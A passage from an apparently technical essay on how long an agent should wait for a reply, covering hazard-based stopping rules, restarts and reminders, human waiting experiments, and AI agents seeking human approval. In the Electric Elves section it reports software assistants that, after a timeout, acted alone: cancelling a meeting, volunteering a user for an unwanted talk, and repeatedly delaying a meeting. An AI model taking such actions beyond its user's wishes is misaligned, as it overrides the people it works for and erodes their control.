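If the hazard rises and then falls, it can cross c/r twice, and only the second crossing is a possible stopping point. The agent must still compare waiting until then with leaving at once. At the support desk described earlier, the average wait is 53 minutes. If a reply is worth an hour of waiting, the second crossing comes after about 11 hours. Almost every request has been answered by then, so the agent should in effect wait until the reply comes. If a reply is worth only 50 minutes of waiting, the agent should leave at once.

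The agent doesn't need to set its limit in advance. Mandelbaum and Shimkin note that it would stop at the same time if it decided again at every moment, as long as the costs stay the same and it updates its forecast by Bayes' rule.

### Limits for the running example

In the lognormal running example, the hazard peaks within seconds, so only its later fall matters for any reply worth a reasonable wait. The hazard falls to 0.1 per hour after about 4.8 hours, which is the best limit for a reply worth ten hours. It falls to 0.01 per hour after about 80 hours, which is the best limit for a reply worth 100 hours. For a reply worth 1,000 hours, the best limit is about 47 days.

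The table gives the expected gain from several limits, in hours of waiting cost.

| Longest wait | Chance of a reply | Average time spent waiting | Gain if a reply is worth 10 hours | Gain if a reply is worth 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 54% | 0.6 hours | 4.8 | 53.0 |
| 4.8 hours | 75% | 1.8 hours | 5.7 | 73.2 |
| 1 day | 90% | 4.7 hours | 4.3 | 85.3 |
| 80 hours | 96% | 8.2 hours | 1.4 | 87.7 |
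| 1 week | 98% | 10.8 hours | −1.0 | 87.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 27.7 hours | −17.7 | 72.3 |

Having a limit of roughly the right size matters much more than finding the exact one. For the 100-hour reply, waiting up to a week is more than twice the best limit, but it reduces the expected gain by less than an hour. For the ten-hour reply, waiting without a limit turns a gain of 5.7 hours into a loss of 17.7 hours.

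The limit is easier to find under a power law. The Pareto hazard is a/t, which falls to c/r when t = a × r/c, where r/c is the reply's worth measured in waiting time. An agent with no records has to assume a Pareto with a = 1, so it should wait for about r/c.

### A long expected wait is not a reason to stop

After an hour of silence in the running example, the expected remaining wait is 58 hours, almost six times the ten hours a reply is worth. The agent should still wait until hour 4.8, because stopping then avoids the very long waits that make the average so high. Between hour one and hour 4.8, it has a 46% chance of a reply, for an expected benefit of 4.6 hours, and it waits 2.6 hours on average.

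An agent that stopped whenever the expected remaining wait exceeded the reply's worth would give up too early. It would never wait for the reply worth ten hours, because the expected wait is already 28 hours at the start. It would give up on the reply worth 100 hours after about 4.4 hours instead of 80, which would cut its expected gain from 88 hours to 72. The expected remaining wait is the right test only for an agent that must choose between leaving now and waiting until the reply comes.

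Time already spent waiting affects the decision only through the hazard, as evidence about what is likely to happen next. The cost of that time cancelled out in the derivation, so it is not a reason to continue or to stop. A colleague who takes over a four-hour-old request should keep waiting for exactly as long as the original sender would have.

This evidence can favour staying. At the support desk, an agent should not start waiting for a reply worth 50 minutes of waiting. But if it has already waited half an hour by mistake, the expected remaining wait has fallen to 30 minutes, and it should stay. A colleague who arrived at that moment should stay too, so the decision doesn't depend on an unwillingness to write off the lost half-hour, though it might look that way to an onlooker.

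*Deciding to Curtail Persistence*, a chapter on the psychology of waiting, argues that people can err by waiting too long because of sunk costs as easily as by waiting too little. The sunk-cost error is hard to detect from behaviour alone. People who have waited a long time may be unlikely to quit only because the impatient ones have already left. The same selection effect makes the hazard fall in a pool of helpers who differ from one another.

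If waiting has no downside, the threshold c/r is zero, and any chance of a reply justifies leaving the request open. This remains true if the hazard keeps falling, and even if the expected wait is infinite because some requests never reach anyone. A falling hazard therefore justifies acting without an answer only if the delay also has a downside.

### Three ways to end a wait

An agent can stop waiting by withdrawing the request, working on something else while the request stays open, or going ahead without an answer. The same rule applies to the first two, with different values of r.

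Withdrawing the request gives up the whole value of the reply, while turning to other work gives up very little because the reply can still come. Sitting idle saves only the work that would be lost in dropping the task and picking it up again later. If that loss is an hour of work, the agent in the running example should sit idle for about 11 minutes before switching. If it is close to zero, as it may be for a program that can save its place, the agent should start something else at once.

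An agent also loses less by leaving a request open if it does other work in the meantime. Suppose a reply is worth ten hours of idle waiting, and an idle agent would withdraw its request after 4.8 hours. If other useful work cuts the hourly loss from the delay to a tenth, the same reply is worth 100 hours of waiting, and the agent should leave the request open for 80 hours. An agent should therefore usually start other work long before it withdraws its request.

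Acting without approval requires a separate calculation. Suppose helpers approve nine in ten requests for an action that would gain 20 hours if the helper approves of it and lose 500 hours if the helper would have refused. An answer is worth 18 hours on average, since the agent would act only after a yes. Acting without an answer would lose 32 hours on average, because the expected gain is 18 hours and the expected loss is 50. Dropping the action would neither gain nor lose any hours.

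A lower chance of a reply makes waiting less attractive, but it doesn't strengthen the case for acting without approval over dropping the action. When waiting is no longer worthwhile, this agent should drop the action. If a wrong action would lose only 50 hours, acting without approval would gain 13 hours on average. But that calculation applies only if the agent is entitled to make the decision, and it may have sent the request because it is not.

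Silence can also be evidence about what the answer would be. Suppose helpers who would say yes reply at a rate of one per hour, while those who would say no delay giving bad news and reply at a quarter of that rate. After four hours of silence, the chance that the answer would be yes has fallen from 90% to 31%. Acting without approval would have gained 13 hours on average at the start, but would now lose 28.

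### Costs that rise with the delay

The rule so far assumes that every hour of waiting costs the same. Mandelbaum and Shimkin had reason to doubt this. In a standard model of a telephone queue, the hazard never falls, so a caller who isn't answered immediately should either hang up at once or hold until someone answers. Real callers instead wait for a while and then hang up. Mandelbaum and Shimkin cite AT&T studies in which 44% of callers gave up when the wait was 15 seconds, and 69% when it was 30 seconds.

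They suggested that the cost of waiting might have two parts: the value of the lost time, which grows roughly in proportion to the wait, and the caller's impatience, which may grow faster. An agent's costs can also accelerate, for example because the delay holds up more colleagues as the day goes on.

Shimkin and Mandelbaum (2004) extended the rule to such cases in *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues*. Let C(t) be the total cost of waiting until t and R(t) the value of a reply that arrives at t. The threshold is C′(t)/R(t), the marginal cost of waiting divided by the current value of a reply. It rises as a deadline approaches because a later reply is worth less, and the agent should stop waiting once a reply would be worthless.

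In the running example, if a reply is worth ten hours of waiting at the initial cost and the hourly cost rises by a quarter of its initial level every hour, the best waiting limit falls from 4.8 hours to about 2.5. Rising costs can also justify giving up on a helper whose hazard is constant. If that hazard is 0.5 per hour, the best limit is 16 hours under the same rising costs, but with a constant hourly cost the agent should wait until the reply comes.

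If the threshold and the hazard both change over time, they can cross several times, and the agent must compare the gain at each possible stopping point. Shimkin and Mandelbaum also study a simpler "myopic" rule: leave as soon as waiting a little longer is no longer worthwhile. They consider this rule plausible for people, who may decide from moment to moment and know little about long waits.

The myopic rule works badly when helpers keep office hours. The earlier helper replies only from nine to five, so at 5 p.m. the hazard drops to zero and the myopic agent leaves. But the expected remaining wait is 18.3 hours, so an agent should stay overnight if the reply is worth 20 hours of waiting and leave at five if it is worth ten. If waiting overnight is little or no burden, only about 2.3 hours of the expected wait count against the reply's value, and the agent should keep the request open even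 when the reply is worth ten hours.

*Homogeneous customers renege from invisible queues at random times under deteriorating waiting conditions* (Haviv and Ritov, 2001) models identical callers who share a queue and find each extra minute of waiting worse than the last. Under some assumptions about how waiting gets worse, the only stable outcome is for callers to give up at random times. If everyone hung up after exactly ten minutes, a caller who held on slightly longer would find nobody ahead in the queue, and so would do better by waiting. Identical AI agents that send requests to one helper could face the same problem if they all use the same time limit.

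### Mistakes about the tail

An agent can find a good stopping time without knowing much about very long waits. A Weibull curve with the same median and 90th percentile as the running example's lognormal makes very long waits much less likely. But for a reply worth ten hours of waiting, the stopping time is almost the same, at 4.5 hours under the Weibull and 4.8 under the lognormal.

For a 100-hour reply, the two limits are further apart, at 156 hours for the Weibull and 80 for the lognormal. The Weibull justifies a longer wait because its tail is lighter, which gives a request that is several days old a better chance of a reply soon. But an agent that uses the Weibull limit when the lognormal is correct loses only about half an hour of an expected gain of 88 hours. The loss is small because few requests are still pending after 80 hours, and waiting longer for those loses about as much as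 it gains.

Requests that never get a reply have a larger effect. If 10% of requests are never seen and the rest follow the running example, the best waiting limit falls from 4.8 hours to 3.2 for a reply worth ten hours, and from 80 hours to 30 for a reply worth 100 hours. In the second case, an agent that overlooked the unseen requests and waited up to 80 hours would lose about 3.6 hours of a possible gain of 74.5. It would make this error if its records included only answered requests.

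Giving up also limits what an agent can learn. Zohar, Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2002), in *Adaptive Behavior of Impatient Customers in Tele-Queues*, point out that a caller who hangs up learns only that the full wait would have been longer than the time they waited. An agent that withdraws every request at 4.8 hours never sees a later reply, so it can't discover that its limit is too short. It can avoid this by leaving some old requests open while it does other work.

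### Do people stop at the right time?

McGuire and Kable tested this with 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall. Each had ten minutes to earn money. A light on a laptop screen stayed on for a random time, after which participants earned 15 cents, but they could instead take one cent at any moment and start a new trial. Every trial ended with a two-second pause. Half the participants faced delays spread evenly between 0 and 12 seconds, and the other half faced the heavy-tailed delays described earlier, with a median of 3.6 seconds.

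The hazard rule gives the best strategy in both conditions. Waiting one more second costs a participant what they could earn in that second on new trials, about 1.9 cents under the best strategy. A matured reward is worth 14 cents more than quitting, so the cost-benefit ratio is about 0.136 per second. In the heavy-tailed condition, the hazard falls below this ratio at 2.13 seconds, so that is the best time to quit.

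With evenly spread delays, the hazard starts at 0.083 per second and rises. For the first 4.5 seconds, it is too low to make one more second worthwhile on its own, but quitting is still a mistake because the hazard later becomes much higher. Participants who always waited would earn about $11.25, compared with $3 for those who always took the penny.

| | Evenly spread delays | Heavy-tailed delays |
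|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | Always wait | Quit after about 2 seconds |
| Best possible earnings | About $11.25 | About $11.40 |
| Median earnings | $10.69 | $7.29 |
| Median willingness to wait, out of 11 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| The same, leaving out trials quit within a second | 10.7 seconds | 7.4 seconds |

Participants responded to the delays they experienced, and the two groups began to differ within about a minute. With evenly spread delays, 12 of the 20 earned within a dollar of the best possible total. The heavy-tailed group did much worse. On some trials people took the penny immediately, and on the others they tended to wait far too long. These opposite errors produced a median willingness to wait of 3.3 seconds, which is close to the best limit. Waiting for every reward would have earned only about $6.

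McGuire and Kable suggest several reasons for the difference. People can quit too early or too late when delays are heavy-tailed, but only too early when delays are evenly spread. Some people may also have started out inclined to be patient, or wanted to find out how long the delays were. *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012) reports later experiments in which people again adjusted their persistence to the delays they experienced. It argues that someone who starts waiting and then gives up may be acting rationally rather than losing self-control.

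Two other laboratories obtained similar results. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* (Fung, Bode and Murawski, 2017), 50 people in Melbourne alternated between the same two kinds of delay, and the colour of a token showed which one applied. The 48 people analysed quit at about three times the rate when delays were heavy-tailed. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the higher rate of pay available in that condition, but the best possible earnings differed by only 2%, so the shape of the delays is a more likely explanation.

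The participants had fasted for four hours. Between some rounds, half drank a sweet, caloric solution and the rest drank water. The caloric drink made people quit sooner in both conditions, although it didn't affect the delays. With heavy-tailed delays, those who had it earned 1.78 cents per second, compared with 1.64 for those who drank water. Quitting earlier probably helped because people had been waiting too long.

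In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* (2017), Lempert, McGuire and colleagues gave 120 people a version of the waiting task in which quitting paid nothing. This removed the temptation to quit for pennies, so the measure of patience no longer mixed the two errors. With heavy-tailed delays, the best time to quit was 2.22 seconds, and only five of the 60 people in that condition were willing to wait less than that on average. Putting an arm in ice water for three minutes beforehand made no overall difference to how well people judged when to quit.

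In these experiments, people faced the same kind of delay dozens of times within minutes and saw the result of each decision. An employee waiting for a manager gets far less practice and has more trouble seeing what is lost by waiting.

Evidence from real queues is less favourable to the rule. Zohar and colleagues studied a bank's 1999 call-centre records for customers who had to wait for technical help with internet services. The average wait was about 100, 140, 180 and 240 seconds at four times of day, but 38% of these customers hung up each time. If patience were fixed, more people should have given up when waits were longer. Callers seem to have been more patient when they could expect a longer wait.

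The hazard rule would usually predict the opposite, that callers give up sooner in a slower queue, because each extra minute offers a smaller chance of an answer. Zohar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people often adapt their patience to the wait they expect. But the records can't separate this adaptation from differences between callers. Someone who phones at 11:30 at night may need help more urgently, or have less else to do, than someone who phones at 8:30 in the morning. The average wait also includes the time spent by people who hung up, so patient callers would have made it longer.

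## Does asking again shorten the wait?

An agent that has had no reply can also ask again. The simplest mathematical treatment is to assume that the second request works exactly as the first did when it was sent. *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) analyses this case for any task of random length, such as a computer search that may get stuck. In a "sharp restart", the agent abandons an attempt after a fixed time τ, the timer, and starts again.

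### The mean wait with restarts

Let M(τ) be the mean wait for an agent that restarts every τ hours. Each attempt lasts, on average, the integral of S from 0 to τ. With probability S(τ) the attempt fails, and the agent is back where it started, with a mean wait of M(τ) still ahead. So

M(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt + S(τ)M(τ)

and solving for M(τ) gives

M(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt / (1 − S(τ))

The denominator is the chance of a reply before the timer runs out. In their first eight hours, the 100 logged requests spent a total of 258 hours pending and received 84 replies. Restarting every eight hours would therefore give a mean wait of 258/84, or 3.1 hours, compared with 6.4 without restarts.

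To see when restarting helps, split the original mean wait m(0) at the timer. It equals the integral of S up to τ plus S(τ)m(τ), the share still pending multiplied by their expected remaining wait. Substituting this into the formula gives

m(0) − M(τ) = (S(τ)/(1 − S(τ))) × (m(τ) − m(0))

Restarting lowers the mean wait exactly when the expected remaining wait, at the moment the timer runs out, is longer than the mean wait for a new request. This is true for every timer length if the hazard always falls, but restarting has no effect on the wait if the hazard is constant.

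If the hazard rises over time, restarting a request lengthens the expected wait. At the support desk described earlier, the mean wait is 53 minutes, and a request that is half an hour old has 30 minutes left on average. An agent that asked again every half-hour, and went to the back of the queue each time, would wait 2.6 hours on average.

Eliazar and Reuveni also give a test that doesn't involve a curve. If the standard deviation of the waits is larger than their mean, some timer lowers the mean. In the Yahoo data, the standard deviation was about 14 days and the mean was 19 hours, so the condition holds. If the mean is infinite, as it is when some requests never reach anyone, every timer lowers it, because M(τ) is always finite.

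### Too good to be true

After a day of silence in the running example, the expected remaining wait is 230 hours, up from 28 at the start. According to the formula, restarting is therefore better than continuing to wait, and restarting on a shorter timer is better still.

| Restart every | Mean wait | Average number of repeat requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28 hours | 0 |
| Week | 11 hours | 0.02 |
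| Day | 5.2 hours | 0.11 |
| Hour | 67 minutes | 0.9 |
| Minute | 13 minutes | 12 |
| Six seconds | 9 minutes | 93 |

In the running example, the best timer is about six seconds. Eliazar and Reuveni show that M(τ) equals 1/h(τ) at the best timer, so the agent should restart when the current reply rate has dropped to the average rate that restarting achieves. Still, the bottom row is absurd, and it is hard to believe that hourly repeats would cut the mean wait to 67 minutes, although a mean of 5.2 hours with daily restarts sounds possible.

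The formula assumes that the reply time for each repeat is independent of the earlier ones. Under the fitted lognormal, a new message has about a 1% chance of a reply within six seconds, and the formula treats 94 messages as 94 separate chances. But a helper who was in a meeting when the first message arrived is still there six seconds later. Waiting a day between messages leaves more time for circumstances to change, though the question may be just as hard the next morning.

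If the agent asks again once, after a day, and the new request draws a fresh reply time, the mean wait falls from 28 hours to 7.5. If only one repeat in four draws a fresh reply time and the others change nothing, the mean falls to 23 hours, and most of the gain is lost.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the agent gives up the old request. A reminder usually leaves that request open. If a second helper receives the same question after a day and the first can still answer, the chance of a reply in the next hour is about 55%, compared with 54% for the new request alone and 3% for the old one alone.

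### What a reminder can change

Whether a reminder works much like a new, independent request depends on why the helper hasn't replied. It helps most when nobody saw the first request. In the earlier example, where 10% of requests are never seen and the others get a reply within an hour on average, the chance of ever getting a reply falls to 31% after three hours of silence. A reminder with its own 90% chance of being seen raises that to 93%. If requests go unseen because the address is dead, a reminder sent to the same address leaves the chance at 31%.

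A reminder can also bring a buried message back to the top of the inbox. In the model where 20 newer messages arrive each hour, 51% of requests get a reply. An agent that sends one reminder, once the original is too far down the inbox to be read, raises its chance of a reply to 76%. If every sender with an unanswered message did the same, the reminders would bury other senders' messages, and the chance of a reply would be only about 58%.

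When a helper is slow, a reminder may not shorten the wait, but asking someone else can. Suppose half of the helpers in a pool reply at two per hour and half at 0.1 per hour. The mean wait is 5.3 hours, and after three hours of silence the expected remaining wait is 10 hours, so by the formula, the agent should restart. With a three-hour timer, the predicted mean is 2.5 hours, which is correct if the agent picks a new helper at random each time. If it keeps reminding the same one, the mean stays at 5.3 hours, because each helper's hazard is constant and a reminder doesn't change it. The agent's log looks the same in both cases, so a falling hazard in pooled records isn't evidence that reminders work.

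If the helper is away, a reminder does nothing until they return, although it may then put the request nearer the top.

Reminders can also make things worse. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2018) reports a field experiment with a charity in which reminders increased donations but also led more people to unsubscribe from the mailing list. A second experiment gave evidence that people anticipate the hidden costs of reminders. A colleague can't unsubscribe from an agent as easily, but can mute it or learn to skip its messages. A helper who knows that a reminder always comes may also put off every request until it arrives. In either case, the agent's records of past waits would no longer match its current ones.

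### Trials of reminders

The evidence closest to an agent's situation comes from overdue code reviews at Microsoft. In *Nudge*, Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues (2020) followed 12,356 pull requests that had stayed open longer than a statistical model predicted. They randomly assigned each one to no reminder, a basic reminder or a targeted one. The targeted reminder went out only after at least 24 hours without activity, and it addressed the author or reviewer who was holding up the request.

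| | Pull requests | Mean time from opening to closing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3,856 | 197.2 hours | |
| Basic reminder | 4,117 | 112.6 hours | −43% |
| Targeted reminder | 4,383 | 77.7 hours | −61% |

The effects are large, and random assignment makes it likely that the reminders caused them. Their size is less certain because a few very old pull requests can change the mean a lot. The trial measured the time until a pull request closed, which includes time the author spent working on it and covers abandoned changes as well as accepted ones.

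Among developers who rated the reminder they received, 53% marked the basic version as not useful, compared with 22% for the targeted version. One author who received the basic version already knew that the request was late and was waiting for a reviewer. The targeted version still irritated some people, including a developer who received it during a holiday and another whose change depended on a different pull request. Microsoft's tool sent only one reminder per request, so the trial can't show whether a second or third would have helped.

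Maddila and colleagues also report that 82% of the pull requests closed within a week of a reminder. That figure alone is weak evidence that reminders help, because in the running example, 80% of requests still pending after a day get a reply within another week without any reminder.

Meta (2022) built a similar tool, Nudgebot, which sends a chat message about a stale code change to the reviewers most likely to respond. In its experiment, average time in review fell by 7%, and the share of changes that waited more than three days fell by 12%. One reason the effect was smaller than Microsoft's is that Meta averaged over all changes, most of which were never overdue, while Microsoft counted only late ones. Meta also tries to choose better reviewers from the start. A new recommendation system that used working hours and file ownership increased the number of changes reviewed within 24 hours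 by 1.5%.

A quick approval is worth less if the reviewer hasn't read the change properly, so Meta tracks how long reviewers spend looking at each one. It reports no result on this measure for Nudgebot, and Maddila and colleagues left the effect on review quality to later research. They also point out that a reminder doesn't reduce the total work. The reminded developer moves one task forward and delays another, so some of the time one agent saves may be added to someone else's wait.

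Survey researchers have tested reminders far more often. Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, reviewed 758 randomised trials of ways to get more replies. For postal questionnaires, they report these effects on the odds of a response, meaning the chance of a reply divided by the chance of none:

| Reminder | Odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval | Reply rate if it would otherwise be 40% |
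|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1.96 | 1.03 to 3.74 | 57% |
| Electronic | 1.60 | 1.10 to 2.33 | 52% |
| Personalised text message | 1.53 | 0.97 to 2.42 | 50% |

The intervals are wide, and the one for text messages includes no effect. The trials also measured whether people ever replied, so they are better evidence of how many requests go unanswered than of how long answers take. The percentages may not apply to requests for help, because people have less reason to answer a stranger's questionnaire than to help a colleague who is stuck.

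Studies without a comparison group tend to overstate the effect of reminders. *Interventions influencing patient-reported outcomes (PROs) response rates in cancer* describes one such study, in which Baker and colleagues sent patients a reminder letter and a second copy of the questionnaire after five weeks, and the completion rate rose from 57% to 70%. Some of those patients would have replied anyway. An agent that wants to measure the effect of its own reminders should choose at random which overdue requests get one, then compare the two groups.

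### A lower mean with longer extreme waits

An agent with a deadline may care less about the mean than about the chance of a very long wait. Eliazar and Reuveni (2020), in *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart*, show that restarting can improve one and worsen the other. Under their assumptions, a restarted request repeats the first τ hours of the original hazard for ever. The chance of no reply after n full attempts and a further time u is

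S(τ)ⁿ × S(u)

In the long run, the average hazard is therefore −ln S(τ)/τ, which is the original request's average hazard over its first τ hours. Very long waits become rarer if this average is higher than the level the original hazard eventually approaches, and more common if it is lower.

If waits are lognormal, the hazard (the rate of replies among requests still unanswered) eventually falls to zero, so asking again at any fixed interval makes extreme waits rarer. In the running example, asking again every day cuts the chance of a week's silence from 2.2% to one in ten million. So large a drop is another sign that it is too strong to assume each new request draws a fresh, independent wait.

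The mean and the extremes can move in opposite directions only if the hazard both rises and falls. In Eliazar and Reuveni's examples, a task passes to a second server if the first does not finish it in time. An office might work the same way. Suppose a helper answers at a rate of one per hour during the first hour and then forgets the request. After eight hours, the office passes any unanswered request to a deputy, who always answers within the next hour. The mean wait is 3.4 hours, and no wait exceeds nine hours.

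An agent that withdraws its request and sends a new one every two hours gets the helper's attention again each time, and its mean wait falls to 1.6 hours. But each new request restarts the eight-hour clock, so the deputy never sees one. As a result, about one request in 150 waits more than nine hours, and one in 1,100 waits more than 13. If the agent instead leaves the original request open and sends reminders that get the helper's attention again, the mean wait is still about 1.6 hours, and the deputy answers any request still open after eight hours.

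## What should an AI agent do while its request is pending?

An AI agent that has asked for help must decide what to do while it waits. Researchers at the University of Southern California faced this problem in 2000, when they let software assistants handle their meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the project, called the Electric Elves. Each user had an assistant named Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch.

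The AI agent Friday often had to tell colleagues whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time, which the user usually knew better than Friday did. An early version learned from its user's past choices when to ask, but then waited indefinitely for an answer. Meanwhile, the other participants sat waiting in the meeting room because Friday hadn't told them anything.

The researchers then gave Friday a five-minute limit, after which it decided alone. When the limit ran out on one question, an assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe didn't want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its learned rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

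No single limit on waiting could suit every request, because reply times differ too much. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a question at their workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If replies arrive at a constant rate, as they assumed, 63% of workstation replies come within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld replies and 0.2% of decisions about a talk.

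### A plan for the whole wait

The researchers replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance. Some steps hand the decision to a person or take it back, and others allow more time for the decision, for instance by delaying a meeting by 15 minutes.

To compare plans, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, what waiting costs and what it costs to buy time. Take the simple plan of asking, waiting until time T and then deciding alone. Let H be the value of the user's decision, A the value of the agent's own, W(t) the cost of waiting until t, and f(t) the share of requests that get a reply per unit of time. The plan's expected value is

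U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ (H − W(t)) f(t) dt + (A − W(T)) S(T)

and differentiating gives

U′(T) = S(T) [h(T)(H − A) − W′(T)]

This is the hazard-threshold rule again, with the value of a reply equal to H − A, which is how much better the user's decision is than the agent's. A falling reply rate or accelerating waiting costs can justify the agent taking the decision back. In their calculations, Scerri and colleagues kept the reply rate constant for each location and let waiting costs rise exponentially, so Friday stopped waiting only because costs rose.

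The value of three plans, in the units of their model, depended heavily on where the user was:

| Situation | Act alone | Ask, then act alone | Ask, delay the meeting, then act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

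Asking and waiting without a limit scored −277 in the top row and far lower in the others. Delaying the meeting helped slightly when the user was in the office, but it was a mistake when the user was away because a reply was unlikely to come in the extra time.

The final version of Friday worked out a plan for each situation and changed it as the user moved around. It ruled out delaying the same meeting a fourth time. Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating any of the earlier serious mistakes. For most users, Friday made at least half of the delays without asking. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday classed them as late. The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers were among the users, but it ran around the clock in a working office.

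### Several agents and one person

Each Friday had its own user, but one person may now oversee many agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this with a purchasing manager whose agents each handle one purchase. Suppose an agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. It can search past orders, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as extracting suppliers' prices. The manager checks in occasionally and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching after asking, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer first.

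If an agent has no other work left and its question is pending, another search is worthwhile when

q(η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the cost of the manager's time spent answering, w is the cost of one period's delay, a is the chance that the manager is available in any period, and c is the cost of the search. A successful search saves the manager's time and an average wait of 1/a periods. If η and w are both 1, c is 0.1 and the manager is available half the time, the agent should search if its chance of success is above 3.3%. If the manager is available only a tenth of the time, a 1% chance is enough.

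An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without. Suppose a single search has a 50% chance of finding the missing fact, notifying the manager adds a cost of 1, and the other costs are as before. With no other work, the agent should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the manager answers half of the time. With one period of other work, the agent should ask at once, then work while the manager answers, or search if the manager is unavailable. Overall, the manager then answers 75% of the time.

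This plan depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If it can't, it should search first, and its average total cost rises from 3.55 to 3.60. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

Agents that share a manager also affect one another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent but has a 75% chance of being answered by searching, while task B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first, because the agent on task A will probably find its answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free to help with C. No score based on each question alone can always produce the right order.

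Wang and colleagues propose a rule that calculates the lowest possible cost for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share the manager, then uses these figures to estimate how much each question delays the others. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the rule's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. On average, its cost was 18% lower than always asking the most urgent question and 29% lower than having every agent search once before asking. Compared with a version that ignored the other agents, it reduced cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

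Another test applied the rule to purchases made by the language model gpt-6.1-sol, with a scripted manager. When searches were expensive and the manager was available in a quarter of periods, the rule saved an average of 11% compared with the version that ignored the other agents, though the saving varied widely among the ten sets of purchases. The rule saved nothing when searches were expensive but the manager was always available.

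### When silence carries information

The manager in this model is available with the same probability, a, in every period, whatever happened before. An agent that has waited ten periods therefore has the same expected remaining wait, 1/a, as one that has just asked. Wang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, since people often check in for a while, answer several questions and then leave.

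A two-period example shows what changes when availability persists. Suppose the agent needs an answer by the end of the second period and loses 10 points if it misses that deadline. At the start of the second period, it can use 6 points to run a thorough search that is certain to find the answer. One manager has a 50% chance of answering in each period, independently. Another has a 90% chance in each period on responsive days and a 10% chance on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common.

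| | Independent periods | Responsive or busy days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply in the first period | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a reply in the second period after silence in the first | 50% | 18% |
| Average cost of waiting through both periods | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Average cost of searching if the first period is silent | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The managers look identical when the agent sends its question. After one silent period, the agent should keep waiting for the first manager but search if it asked the second, because there is a 90% chance that the second is having a busy day. An agent that applies the independent model to the second manager has an average loss of 4.1 instead of 3.0.

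Because availability tends to persist, a manager who replies is also more likely to be available for other questions. If the second manager answers in the first period, there is an 82% chance that they will be available in the next, so any agent with a question for them should have it ready by then.

To use this evidence, the agent has to keep track of how long its request has been pending. The Electric Elves' planner tracked the clock, the user's location and who held the decision, but not when Friday had asked. That was enough under a constant reply rate. When the rate falls, the wait so far matters: in the running example, a request sent five minutes ago has a 32% chance of a reply in the next half-hour, while one sent six hours ago has a 4% chance, even if both agents face the same deadline. Agents that ask the same person for help should also pool what they know, because the time since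 that person last answered anyone helps each agent estimate its own chance of a reply.

### Asking early and handling late answers

An agent can reduce its idle time by asking before it needs the answer. In the running example, asking an hour ahead saves about 0.6 hours on average, and asking a day ahead saves 4.7 hours. Each extra hour of notice helps only if the request would still be pending by then, so the first hour saves the most. Early notice saves more time on work that tends to wait longer, such as pull requests that take many hours to get a decision.

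Even with a day's notice, one request in ten is still pending when the agent needs the reply, so the agent should leave the work that depends on the answer until last. But each early question interrupts someone and may turn out to be unnecessary. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent with no other work should ask at once if the interruption is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay, but should first search six times if it is as bad as 60.

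The agent can work while it waits only if its software lets a question stay open in the background. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes a test version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that does this. For example, an agent reorganising code might need to know whether old function names must keep working. It posts the question and continues with other changes, and the user answers or skips it later.

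*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar design for approvals. When an action needs someone's permission, the agent receives a reference number and an estimated wait, and can work on other tasks in the meantime. The estimate soon goes out of date if reply times are heavy-tailed.

An agent can update its estimate of the wait only if it knows when it sent the request. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for running groups of AI agents, records the original request, who should respond, how long the wait has lasted and what the agent needs to continue. Before an agent starts a required wait, the system also checks that the recipient can respond without first needing that agent's result. Otherwise both would wait forever, and a forecast based on past reply times would not reveal the deadlock.

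A good time for the agent to revise the forecast is when it finishes other work. If it has worked for four hours without a reply, the chance of one in the next hour has fallen from 54% to 10%. The agent should then save its place in the blocked task and start another, or ask someone else who is entitled to answer.

An agent that moves on but leaves its requests open will often get late answers. By the time one arrives, the agent may have found the answer elsewhere or built something that conflicts with it.

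When an approval arrives late, the agent should check whether anything relevant has changed before acting, and send a new request if so. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* saves the exact action when it asks for permission and runs that saved action if the answer is yes, so the agent can't get approval for one thing and do another. But circumstances may have changed in the meantime. Suppose an agent asks at noon to delete a folder that nobody has used for a year, and the user says yes at six. If a colleague saved a file there at three, the description the user approved is no longer accurate.

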